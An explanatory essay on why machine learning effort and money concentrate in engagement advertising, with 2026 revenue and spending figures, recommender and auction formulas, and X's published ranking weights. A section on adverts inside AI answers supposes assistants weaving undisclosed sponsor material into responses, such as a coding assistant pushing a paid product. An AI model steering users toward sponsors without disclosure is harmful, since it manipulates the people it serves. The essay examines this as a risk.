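# Why machine learning is concentrated in engagement advertising, and which beneficial uses remain underexplored

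## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Machine learning is software that learns from data to predict, rank or generate, instead of following hand-written rules. Doctors and astronomers use it, but the first companies to pay for it at very large scale were internet companies that sell advertising, and in 2026 advertising still funds much of the industry. People inside the industry have long argued about whether so much skill should have gone into advertising. The best-known complaint comes from Jeff Hammerbacher, who joined Facebook in 2006 as one of its first hundred employees and built the team that analysed its data. He said in BusinessWeek's *This Tech Bubble Is Different* (2011) that "the best minds of my generation are thinking about how to make people click ..."

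Hammerbacher had by then left Facebook and co-founded Cloudera, whose software lets customers search very large stores of data, for instance to find a gene that a group of cancer patients share. He liked to ask how the world would differ if the advertising companies used their infrastructure on "great unsolved problems in science". The remark and this follow-up raise the questions of why the effort went into advertising and what was neglected as a result. These need separate answers, because explaining why the effort went into advertising does not show that better uses were available.

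Steve Perlman, an entrepreneur whom BusinessWeek also interviewed, offered an explanation: "Any generation of smart people will be drawn to where the money is." That is probably right, but it doesn't explain why the money was there. The career of DJ Patil, another mathematician in the article, is more informative. Patil had studied weather patterns and, for the US Defense Department, ways to detect biological weapons. At the online marketplace eBay he reused ideas from the weapons project to catch fraud, and by 2011 he was working at a photo-sharing start-up. He said that having a child and a family had made it hard to keep doing research. He easily adapted methods developed for a public purpose to a commercial one, which is some reason to think that such methods can also be adapted in the other direction.

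The complaint annoyed many programmers. Brikman (2014), in *The best minds of my generation are*, replied that a company needs money to reach any goal, however noble, and that for many companies advertising is the best way to earn it. Google, for example, was already spending advertising profits on self-driving cars. Haldar, in *The best minds of my generation*, objected that clicking on adverts is only one application of computing systems that serve many others, and compared the complaint to the idea that an aircraft carrier exists to hold up its flag. Both replies count against the view that advertising work is worthless. They do not settle what was neglected, because the by-products of advertising could be valuable and still be worth less than what the same people would have produced by working on science directly.

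Hammerbacher's remark is also one insider's impression rather than a count of careers. His early work at Facebook was mostly about why the site grew at some universities and not at others. Years later, when he was working full-time in biomedicine, he spoke to Strickler in *Scientist Jeff Hammerbacher on what gets measured*. He could not say he was proud of what his Facebook work had done to the world, but he declined to condemn people who make the same choice.

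### What the software does

One of the Facebook team's projects is a good example of machine learning. The team took everyone who had signed up in a given fortnight, gathered what it knew about them and what they did on the site in those two weeks, and then followed them for six or twelve months. The analysts then fitted a model, a formula whose adjustable numbers a computer tunes until the early behaviour predicts the later behaviour as closely as possible. They can apply such a formula to newcomers, whose later behaviour nobody yet knows. The procedure is the same when X-ray images replace the early behaviour and diagnoses replace the later behaviour. It needs many past cases with recorded outcomes, and it finds what goes along with an outcome, which may not be what causes it. People with many friends on a site may stay because of the friends, or they may be sociable people who would have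 stayed anyway.

One use of such predictions is a recommender system, which predicts how a person will respond to many possible items and chooses which to show and in what order. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual sequence. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A rough filter then picks out a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, a model scores each one, and a last step adjusts the list as a whole, for example to keep one topic from filling it.

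The score comes from the ranking objective, the formula that the system maximises when it orders items. A very simple one would be:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply)

Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 5. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A post with a 4% chance of each scores 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 and appears first, although fewer people would like it. These numbers are invented, and real formulas have many more terms, some for things like the credibility of a source. But the weights affect the ranking in the same way, and people at the company choose them.

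Engagement means measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent, as distinct from what users say they value. The two often differ. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a person may reply to a post out of anger, or watch a video out of temptation. Engineers know this but use engagement anyway, for a practical reason explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. A company may care about revenue, or about whether users are happy and come back next year, but those goals don't help a program decide which post to show one person at one moment. Engagement does, because every post shown produces an immediate record of what the user did with it.

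### How one platform serves two groups

An advertising-funded platform has users, who get a service that is usually free, and advertisers, who pay to reach those users. According to the *Online platforms and digital advertising market study* (2020) by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a platform usually offers its main service free until it has enough users, then earns its money from businesses. Users supply attention and data, which the British submission to the OECD's *Competition in Digital Advertising Markets* (2020) calls the "two key inputs" to targeted advertising. Users also pay indirectly, because advertisers recover their costs in the prices of ordinary goods.

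Each visit therefore calls for predicting both what the user will want to read or watch and which advert will lead to a conversion, the action an advertiser pays to bring about, such as a purchase or an app installation. According to Stray and colleagues, separate recommender systems with different objectives often choose the content and the adverts. The system that picks the next video can raise advertising revenue even if it contains nothing about adverts, because a user who stays longer sees more of them.

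The two groups' interests partly overlap. An advert for something the user was looking for suits everybody. A higher ad load (the share of what a user sees that is advertising) brings in more money per minute but makes the service worse, so a company has to judge how much advertising users will put up with.

### Advertising, engagement ranking and social media

Advertising, engagement and social media can each exist without the others, though critics of the industry often treat them as a single thing. Advertising is a source of revenue, engagement is something a ranking objective can maximise, and social media is a kind of product.

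Search engines sell a great deal of advertising without needing to hold anyone's attention for long. The UK government's *Statement of Scope* for the CMA's study says that keywords in the query trigger search adverts. Someone who types "emergency plumber" has already stated a need, and an advert can meet it in seconds. Gomes (2008), a Google engineer, wrote in *Search quality, continued* that the company judged its search partly by "how quickly you leave", whereas most other sites measured how long people stayed. Google's *Ten things we know to be true* repeats the aim of having people leave quickly and adds that some searches may lead to no adverts. These are a company's descriptions of itself, and Google does gain when people search more often. Still, the difference is real, though it depends more on the service than on the company. Google also owns YouTube, where the main ranking objective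 has been expected watch time.

ChatGPT is another recent case. When OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in the chatbot, it pledged in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". The adverts now run, and OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, lists the context and intent of the current conversation among the factors that decide which advert appears. This is more like search than a feed. However, the pledge is a policy, not a measurement, and according to the same page advertisers can choose to pay by the view, in which case longer conversations can bring in more money.

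Recommender systems also work well without advertising. Netflix uses them for films and Amazon for products. A subscription service needs its customers to renew, and an online shop can rank products directly by expected profit. Recommenders can also use signals other than engagement. For example, Sweden's public broadcaster asks its editors to rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan.

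Social media is older than engagement ranking. Until 2016, Twitter showed people the posts and reposts of the accounts they followed in roughly chronological order, and it was already selling adverts. Facebook and Instagram once showed mainly friends' posts. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia traced how both apps, which Meta owns, turned into feeds that consist largely of strangers' short videos, which a machine-learning system picks to suit each user. The apps still include private messages, search and many other features that have little to do with ranking.

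The three do combine in the advertising-funded feed, where they reinforce one another. According to *Better Feeds*, by the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), a technology policy research centre, short-term gains in clicks, likes and views benefit businesses that sell audiences to advertisers, so companies reward product teams for those gains, and investors reward the companies.

These distinctions affect how to interpret experiments. A trial that pays people to stay off Facebook measures the effect of the whole product, including friends, messages, adverts and ranking, while a trial that only replaces the ranked feed with a chronological one measures the effect of the ranking. Neither measures what would happen if the platform charged a subscription and dropped its adverts.

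### Private and social returns

Which uses of machine learning were neglected in favor of advertising is an economic question, and answering it requires distinguishing private returns from social returns. The private return on an investment is what its owner earns from it. The social return is its value to everyone affected, including the owner. A company that develops a longer-lasting battery profits from the batteries it sells, but rivals who study the design and inventors who build on it also benefit without paying the company. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, gives company research as a standard example of private returns that fall short of social ones.

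An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. The usual example is a factory whose smoke bothers the family next door and perhaps raises their medical bills. The factory's customers pay for none of this harm, so the factory produces more than it would if it had to cover the damage. The knowledge that leaks from the battery company is a beneficial externality, so the company does less research than would be best for everyone.

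Clean air is a public good because one person breathing it leaves no less for others, and nobody can stop people who haven't paid from breathing it. Published scientific findings have much the same properties. Helbling notes that the market may not supply a public good at all if it costs a lot to provide and returns little to the provider, even if the benefit to society is large.

The direction of innovation means which technologies receive research effort, as distinct from the total amount of effort. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) gives the example of early twentieth-century chemistry, in which the same advances led to both synthetic fertiliser and the mass production of explosives. A country could double its research budget and be worse off if all the new money went into explosives. Hammerbacher's complaint is about the direction of Silicon Valley's work, not the amount.

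The mix of machine learning uses goes wrong when owners capture a much smaller fraction of the social value of some uses than of others. Acemoglu builds a formal model on this point. If owners captured the same fraction for every use, private and social returns would still differ, and there might be too little machine learning overall, but private profit would still favour the uses that are worth most.

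### What makes a use underexplored

A use of machine learning is underexplored if we have good reason to expect high social value per dollar from it and it gets far less research or deployment than that value would justify. Value per dollar here means the value of the next dollar spent, because a project that has done a great deal of good may already have all the money it can use.

Low spending is not enough to show that a use is underexplored. Hardly anyone spends money on machine learning to predict lottery numbers, and more spending would be wasted. More plausible ideas can also go unfunded for sound reasons. The data may not exist, or a cheaper tool may already do the job. Sometimes three people can build all that anyone needs, so a small budget is enough. High spending is no better as a guide. Americans in the 2010s spent more on dietary supplements than on antibiotics, although, as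 Acemoglu notes, no well-established studies document that supplements work. A use can also receive a lot of money and remain underexplored, if its value justifies spending even more.

There is a serious case for leaving such judgements to the market, because governments have often backed technologies that failed, and competing companies and scientists are good at trying things out. Acemoglu accepts much of this. He concedes that it is hard to tell objectively whether an untried approach would do better than the current one, or whether researchers' enthusiasm for a topic is a fad. He therefore concentrates on distortions that an outsider can in principle measure, such as the cost of pollution, since correcting those does not require anyone to judge which technologies will succeed.

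The same caution applies to claims about neglected uses of machine learning. Such a claim is much stronger with evidence that the use works, ideally from a randomised trial (an experiment that assigns people or groups to conditions by chance), and a specific reason why companies would pass it up, such as that the people who would benefit cannot pay. If a use seems to work but no one can explain why it is neglected, practitioners may know of a difficulty that outsiders have missed. Even when there is a good explanation for the neglect, the use may have no value if there is no evidence of benefit.

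## How much of machine learning advertising pays for

Companies use machine learning to sell adverts, and they also spend the profits from adverts on machine learning of every kind, including research with no connection to selling. Advertising could therefore fund much of the industry even if most of the work had moved on to other things. Hammerbacher's complaint was about the work clever people were doing, not where the money came from. Company accounts are a good guide to the money, but they seldom show what the computers and the engineers are doing.

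### The advertising market

WPP Media, which buys advertising space for other companies, publishes a widely used estimate of the market's size. Its *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) puts global advertising revenue for the year at $1.3 trillion, excluding US political adverts. That is 8.9% more than in 2025, and the highest share of world output since WPP's records began in 1999. According to The Media Leader, five companies (Google, Meta, Amazon, the TikTok owner ByteDance and the Chinese retailer Alibaba) take 58% of it, or about $750 billion. The ten largest sellers no longer include any traditional media companies.

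Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* gives almost the same percentage, 57.6%, for three companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Amazon. The two figures must describe different markets, because ByteDance and Alibaba sell far more advertising than the difference between the figures. The three-company figure probably excludes China. The three companies' share was 43.8% five years earlier on the same measure, so advertising has become much more concentrated in companies that rely on machine learning.

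Only part of the $1.3 trillion depends on machine learning, because the total includes broadcast television, radio and other media that show everybody the same adverts. A rough estimate counts only social media and search, where software chooses adverts for each person or query. MediaCat's *AI gold rush powering advertising's growth, says WPP Media* gives $465 billion for social media in 2026. exchange4media's *Global ad revenue to grow 8.9% by end of 2026* (2026) puts search, including AI search, at 21.8% of the market, which is about $280 billion. Together, social media and search account for nearly three-fifths of all advertising.

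That is still only the revenue of businesses that use machine learning, and they would earn some of it anyway. A plumber would pay to appear beside searches for "emergency plumber" even if Google matched adverts to queries with hand-written rules. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out online shops and streaming services, which also use predictions to place adverts. Machine learning's contribution is the difference between what these companies earn and what they would earn with cruder methods, which market totals don't measure.

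In the third quarter of 2026, Meta showed 10% more adverts than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. Together, these increases explain nearly all of the 26% growth in its advertising revenue. Meta credited its AI work with raising engagement and improving recommendations. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Ad Revenue Growth Outpaces Alphabet's Google Search & Other at 26%* (2026), however, the company did not quantify AI's contribution. Better predictions can raise the price of an advert, but so can more advertisers competing for the same space.

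### What Meta and Alphabet earn and spend

Meta is the clearest case of a machine learning company funded by advertising. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.60 billion, $63.06 billion of it from adverts. Alphabet depends less on advertising. Google's adverts brought in $82.0 billion of Alphabet's $127.6 billion third-quarter revenue, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a Chinese news report.

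| Third quarter of 2026 | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $64.6bn | $127.6bn |
| Advertising revenue | $63.1bn | $82.0bn |
| Advertising as a share of revenue | 98% | 64% |
| Operating income | $13.0bn | $40.6bn |
| Capital spending | $34.9bn | $51.4bn |
| Free cash flow | −$2.1bn | −$9.1bn |

Capital spending is money spent on things that last, which for these companies are mostly data centres and the machines inside them. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending.

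A year earlier, advertising had made up 72% of Alphabet's revenue. The share fell because Google Cloud, which rents out computing and AI services to other organisations, doubled its revenue to $30.7 billion, while advertising grew 11%. Cloud accounted for about 62% of the company's growth and advertising about 31%. Google also now sells its own AI chips as complete systems. So a growing part of Alphabet's machine learning business serves buyers who pay for it directly.

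Alphabet's profit is more concentrated than its revenue in Google Services, the division that contains search, YouTube and nearly all of the advertising. Google Services had an operating income of $39.2 billion, compared with $11.1 billion for Cloud, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The division also sells subscriptions and devices, so not all of its profit comes from adverts, but advertising brings in about 85% of its revenue. Most of the profit Alphabet can spend on research that earns nothing yet comes from this division.

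Even these profits no longer cover capital spending. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculated that Alphabet's capital spending for the quarter exceeded the operating income of Google Services by about $12 billion. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of new debt and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. Meta's capital spending also exceeded its operating income. According to Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, Meta's capital spending was $34.9 billion, while its operating income would have been only $22.9 billion even without the charge for a settlement with US states over young people's safety.

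Lenders and new shareholders are therefore paying for part of the expansion. They presumably do so partly because the advertising businesses are so profitable, so it is hard to measure advertising's total contribution. AdExchanger (2026) suggests that the largest sellers of adverts are probably using advertising income to fund their AI development. The accounts are consistent with this, but neither Meta nor Alphabet reported how much of its capital spending went to AI.

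Meta and Alphabet account for a large share of the industry's spending. Meta expects capital spending of $135–145 billion in 2026, up from the $115–135 billion it planned at the start of the year. Alphabet spent $132 billion in the first nine months and would need to spend another $63–73 billion to meet its plan. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global whom Gerut quotes, expects technology companies to spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026, almost double the 2025 figure. If her total counts the same kinds of spending, Meta and Alphabet account for a little over two-fifths of it. That share is probably the best single estimate of how much the industry's expansion depends on companies that earn most of their revenue from adverts, but it doesn't show how much of the hardware serves adverts.

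Alphabet has also put some of its advertising profits into companies that sell no advertising, including Anthropic, the AI laboratory that makes the Claude models, and the rocket company SpaceX. Holdings such as these produced a gain of $99 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $8.7 billion in the third, 凤凰网 reports. These figures mostly reflect changes in the value of the shares, so Alphabet can't spend the gains on data centres unless it sells.

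### Computing, staff and research

In the best-known disclosure about computing, *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation*, Gupta and colleagues (2020) reported that recommendation models took up most of the computing that Facebook's data centres used to run trained machine learning models. The finding is six years old and covers only one company. It also leaves out the computing needed to train the models, and includes the ranking of friends' posts as well as the choice of adverts.

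That share is not a reliable estimate for 2026. Meta's data centres now also train and run Muse Wonder, which the company calls its first frontier model, meaning one that competes with the most capable systems available. Advertising models, including Meta's GEM, have grown as well, so the share that goes to recommendation could have risen or fallen. The third-quarter results do not show which, because the company does not separate AI from its other capital spending, let alone recommendation from other AI. Alphabet's share is harder still to estimate because many of its machines run Cloud customers' own workloads.

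Staff numbers would be the most direct test of Hammerbacher's remark, but there is little evidence on them. In its outlook for 2026, Meta expected pay to be the second-largest cause of rising costs, after infrastructure, because it was hiring technical staff, particularly for AI. Those staff may work on adverts, feeds or Muse, so a higher wage bill does not show that more work is going into advertising. It also does not show that Meta employs more people, as the company cut jobs in May 2026 and recorded $1.18 billion of severance costs in the second quarter (Meta, 2026). Engineers who make data centres more reliable are also hard to classify, because the adverts and the chatbot run on the same equipment.

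Published research is a flawed measure for a different reason, because companies choose what to publish. A company gains little by explaining to rivals how it predicts which adverts people will click on, so a count of papers would understate the work that goes into advertising. It could also misrepresent where the benefits went. In 2017, when advertising supplied the great majority of Google's revenue, its researchers published the transformer, the design that ChatGPT and most other large language models use. In accounting terms, advertising paid for that research, and OpenAI built a business on it without paying Google for the idea. The battery company in the previous section creates the same kind of beneficial externality.

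The evidence that advertising funds machine learning is thus much stronger than the evidence on what machine learning is used for. Advertising supplies nearly all of Meta's revenue and most of Alphabet's, and these companies are among the largest investors in machine learning. This doesn't establish that most machine learning work in 2026 is about advertising, because the companies' financial accounts are consistent with a wide range of shares.

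### AI companies that charge their customers

OpenAI and Anthropic are the main evidence against the idea that advertising still pays for machine learning. Both earn most of their money from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use their models. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put their combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July. Annualised revenue scales recent sales up to a full year, rather than counting money already earned.

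On the same basis, the third-quarter advertising revenue of Google and Meta comes to about $580 billion a year, nearly six times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The whole advertising market is thirteen times as large as the two laboratories' revenue, but much of that market would exist without machine learning, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little else. Advertising is still by far the larger source of money, but it is no longer the only very large one. The laboratories' revenue is about equal to the roughly $106 billion by which the whole advertising market is expected to grow in 2026.

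Any such comparison involves some double counting. AI laboratories rent computing from cloud companies, so a dollar that a law firm pays for an AI model can appear again in a cloud provider's revenue. Adding Google Cloud's sales to those of the laboratories would therefore overstate the industry's non-advertising revenue. Revenue also does not measure profit. The laboratories have needed large sums from investors to pay for their models, while advertising has been profitable for two decades.

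Before large language models, few products let an ordinary person or a small firm buy machine learning directly and use it for whatever they liked. Once such products existed, many people paid for them. Machine learning may therefore have been concentrated in advertising partly because of what the technology could do at the time and partly because of the profits that advertising offered.

### Advertising comes to AI assistants

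OpenAI, which already sold subscriptions, began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August the adverts were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which presents advertising as one of the company's main sources of revenue, alongside subscriptions, sales to companies and fees for access to its models. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers then rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000, and describes the expansion into more countries as an attempt to help cover the company's AI costs.

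*Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports newer figures that Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave in early December. ChatGPT's advertising revenue was running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days for online shopping. The lower figure is probably the better guide to an ordinary month. It equals about 6% of the $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI has projected for 2026, but the true share for the year will be smaller because advertising revenue started from zero in February.

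OpenAI earns much less from advertising per user than Meta does. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so even the Cyber Monday rate comes to about $3 a year for each of them. Meta's advertising revenue comes to roughly $70 a year for each person who uses its apps daily. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because daily users bring in more revenue than weekly ones and not every ChatGPT user sees adverts, but it suggests how much OpenAI could gain by becoming more like Meta. Advertisers may not go along with this, however. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that, days before the August announcement, advertising agencies had been complaining on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT adverts.

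WPP Media expects AI search of this kind to bring in $5.1 billion in 2026, about 0.4% of the advertising market, and more than $100 billion by 2030. A twentyfold increase in four years is a bold forecast from a company that earns its money by placing adverts. WPP Media also expects advertising to be the main way of making AI services affordable to large numbers of people.

Since December 2025, Meta has instead used people's conversations with its AI assistant, in most countries, to help choose the posts and adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who asks about hiking trails may later see adverts for boots. The conversations can therefore earn advertising revenue without containing any adverts.

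Meta has also considered charging commerce fees on Muse, its AI agent, which carries out tasks for users as well as answering questions. Meta would receive a fee when the agent helped to make a sale, much as it would for an advert that the advertiser pays for only on conversion. If every shop paid the same percentage, Meta would have no reason to steer a user from one shop to another at the same price. It would still earn more from an expensive purchase than from a cheap one, and nothing if the agent advised the user to keep an old phone for another year.

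These moves make AI assistants more like the older platforms, but so far only partly. Monthly subscriptions give the companies a reason to provide good answers, whether or not any advertiser benefits. How similar assistants become to the older platforms probably depends on how much of their income the companies end up earning from people who don't subscribe.

### Adverts beside an answer and inside it

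How advertising affects an assistant depends largely on where the advert goes. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that OpenAI's system uses a language model to infer what a person wants from several turns of the conversation, then holds an auction and displays the sponsored result. When it announced the adverts in January 2026, OpenAI promised to label them, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers.

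Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, distinguish static advertisements, which have fixed content and stand apart from the rest of the page, from generative advertisements, in which the sponsor's material goes into the model along with everything else it uses to write the answer. The paper describes what companies could build and does not document any company doing it. The process starts when a user asks for, say, the best running shoes under $100. The system looks up ordinary information about shoes and, at the same time, fetches sponsored material, perhaps after an auction among shoe companies. The language model then uses both to write a single answer, in which a new brand that has paid appears among the established ones.

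The sponsor's influence can also be harder to notice. A coding assistant might recommend a commercial product where a free one would do, or a research assistant might favour papers from a publisher that has paid for this. The user has not asked what to buy and has little reason to suspect a sales pitch.

Wu and Bao propose that adverts should not make the answer much worse, and they state the condition as a formula:

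usefulness of the answer with adverts ≥ α × usefulness of the answer without adverts

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that somebody has to choose. A value of 0.95 would let adverts make an answer up to 5% less useful. Choosing α is like setting the ad load of a feed, except that people can see how many adverts are in a feed and leave if there are too many. A person who receives a sponsored answer never sees the one they would have received otherwise, so they cannot easily tell how much less useful the advertising has made it.

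Mixing the two kinds of material could also damage the model over time, because companies use people's reactions to its answers as training data. If the sponsored passages stay in that data without a label, the model may learn to keep recommending the product after the sponsor stops paying. Removing the passages could teach the model to invent things, because people's reactions would then refer to text that is no longer there.

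Regulators would find generative adverts harder to check. An inspector can check whether a television advert's health claims have support, but a language model may word its answer differently each time and for each user, so the inspector may be unable to reproduce the answer that prompted a complaint. As a remedy, Wu and Bao propose that the system record which source contributed to each part of an answer. A company could then label the sponsored parts, and an outsider with access to the records could check whether it had.

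## How predictions become advertising revenue

Social media companies usually keep secret how their software chooses posts and adverts, but X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that ranks its posts. It is the only major social network to have done so, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

Twitter, now X, published an early version of the system's code in 2023. X released the code for a redesigned system in January 2026 and expanded it in May and August. The code is in a repository called x-algorithm on the code-sharing site GitHub. It covers the ranking of posts in far more detail than the choice of adverts.

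### One visit to the feed

X (2026) describes how it selects posts for "For You", its default feed. When a user opens the feed, the system first looks up which accounts the user follows and which posts the user has recently liked, replied to and shared. It then gathers candidate posts from two main sources. One program keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Another searches the rest of X for posts from accounts the user does not follow.

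The search represents each user and each post as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. One neural network produces the user's embedding from their history, and a second produces an embedding for each post. The system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A high total suggests that the user is likely to respond to the post. This test is crude but fast enough to apply to a huge number of posts.

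Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. A larger model predicts how likely the user is to take each of many actions on each remaining post. This model is adapted from the Grok language model built by Musk's company xAI. PPC Land (2026) reports that the January version predicted 15 actions. By August it predicted about sixty, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the newer code.

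The system combines these predictions into one score for each post and sorts the posts by score. It selects 50 of the few thousand candidates and shows 35. The other 15 are spares, because a last check removes posts that are spam, too violent or already deleted.

The software inserts adverts after it ranks the posts. It identifies the posts that advertisers would accept next to their adverts, then places the adverts among them. This can change the order of the posts, so advertisers' preferences can affect even the unpaid part of the feed.

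What the user does next becomes training data for later versions of the model. These data cover only posts that the system showed. If the model underrates a new author, few people see that author's posts, so there is little data to correct the mistake. X's code partly deals with this by sometimes moving a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to about fifteenth or sixteenth place.

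### The feed formula

X's basic score works like the simple formula for likes and replies given earlier, but covers many more actions:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The symbol Σ means the system adds up the results for all the actions. Likes, replies and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. In January X withheld the weights "for security reasons", but the August release included them, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The table compares some of the August weights with the 2023 weights collected by PostEverywhere, which sells social media tools. The August figure for "not interested" comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, who reads each release of the code.

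| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" (2023: any negative feedback) | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Many users divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. That is a misreading, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, because the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer and not counts of what other people have done. They are also larger for rare actions, which would otherwise hardly affect the score. Suppose the model gives a user a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying, a 0.1% chance of copying the link and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. These probabilities are invented, but with the August weights they give:

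score = 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.023 = 0.097

The like and the reply contribute equally, although a reply's weight is ten times that of a like. The report subtracts about half as much as the like adds.

The system then adjusts the scores in several ways. It multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. If one author has several candidate posts, the highest-scoring keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5% and the one after that about 44%, down to a minimum of 25%. Without this rule, a favourite author who posts often could fill the top of the feed.

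X changes the weights often. In 2023, *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP at New York University, reported that a reply counted 27 times as much as a repost, twice the figure in PostEverywhere's list. The figures probably differ because Twitter halved the weight in between. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote at the time for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the company had already updated the file once.

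The weight of "not interested" also changed, from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December. The weight of a like rose to 0.708 over the same period, so the penalty became slightly milder relative to likes. One "not interested" offset 86 likes in August and 79 in December.

Some changes respond to problems with what the formula promotes. Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, said that predicted replies had been the main reason people saw posts designed to make them angry. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quotes Bier as saying that X therefore gave replies "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post". In the August code, the boost adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, so a reply counts four times as much. The boost applies to original posts when the author and the reader follow each other.

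X also scores posts on how long it predicts people will look at them. In August each predicted second of viewing added 0.004 to the score, so 125 seconds counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Narayanan had praised the 2023 formula for apparently not counting whether people paused on a post, because he worried that people can't help staring at some content they would never choose to share. Finishing a post may be a better sign of interest than pausing on it, but both are only records of behaviour.

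### What the published code leaves out

Besides the weights, the formula uses probabilities, which come from a model trained on data about users. Narayanan argued that Twitter could not release the data or the trained models in 2023 without violating users' privacy. He added that data matter much more than code, because two models with different designs but the same training data will usually behave more alike than two with the same design but different data.

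In May 2026 X added a small trained model, so outsiders can now run the process from start to finish, though its predictions may not match those of the full-sized model X uses. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget after the January release that such releases give a "pretense" of transparency, because nobody can use them for a real audit. The later releases partly address this complaint, since anyone can now read the weights, but researchers still can't use them to find out why a particular person saw a particular post.

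Outsiders also cannot confirm that the public code matches what X runs. In December 2026, for example, Mick found new code that gives a post no credit for predicted replies if it seems designed to solicit them. The public files did not include the final setting that turns this rule on, so Mick could only guess that it was active.

X's published code leaves out the advert auction, the most important omission for understanding revenue. Musk had promised to publish the code that recommends adverts as well as posts, but PPC Land found nothing in the January release about how X ranks adverts or sets their prices. The module that X added in May places adverts in the feed and keeps them away from sensitive posts, but it doesn't decide which advertisers get the space or what they pay.

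### How an auction chooses the advert

The general method is well known. Each time a space becomes available, the platform holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. Many of them bid an amount per conversion, so the platform has to estimate what each bid is worth for one impression, meaning one showing of the advert:

value per impression = bid × P(click) × P(conversion given click)

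P stands for probability, so the last term is the chance that someone who clicks goes on to buy. The formula turns bids for different actions into a common unit. For an advertiser who pays by the click, it uses only the first two terms.

In a simplified example, two advertisers compete for the same space:

| | Advertiser A | Advertiser B |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per conversion | $20 | $50 |
| Probability of a click | 0.02 | 0.01 |
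| Probability of a conversion given a click | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Conversions per thousand impressions | 1 | 0.3 |
| Value per thousand impressions | $20 | $15 |

A wins with the lower bid because its advert is more than three times as likely to lead to a conversion. Under a second-price rule, the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up. B's advert is worth $15 per thousand impressions and A expects one conversion from those impressions, so A pays $15 per conversion. This rule is attractive because A's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so A has little reason to bid less than a conversion is worth to it. Real platforms use several pricing rules, some more complicated.

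Platforms usually also add or subtract an amount for quality, based on signs such as how likely people are to hide the advert. If the platform deducted $6 per thousand impressions because it judged A's advert annoying, A's total would fall to $14 and B would win. The platform gives up money today in the hope of keeping users.

Suppose there is no deduction, but the model overestimates B's conversion probability by 40%, at 0.042 instead of 0.03. B's advert appears to be worth $21 per thousand impressions, so B wins. The model predicts 0.42 conversions per thousand impressions, so to match A's $20, the platform charges B $20 ÷ 0.42, or about $47.62 per conversion. B gets only 0.3 conversions per thousand impressions, so the platform earns 0.3 × $47.62, or about $14.29, instead of $15.

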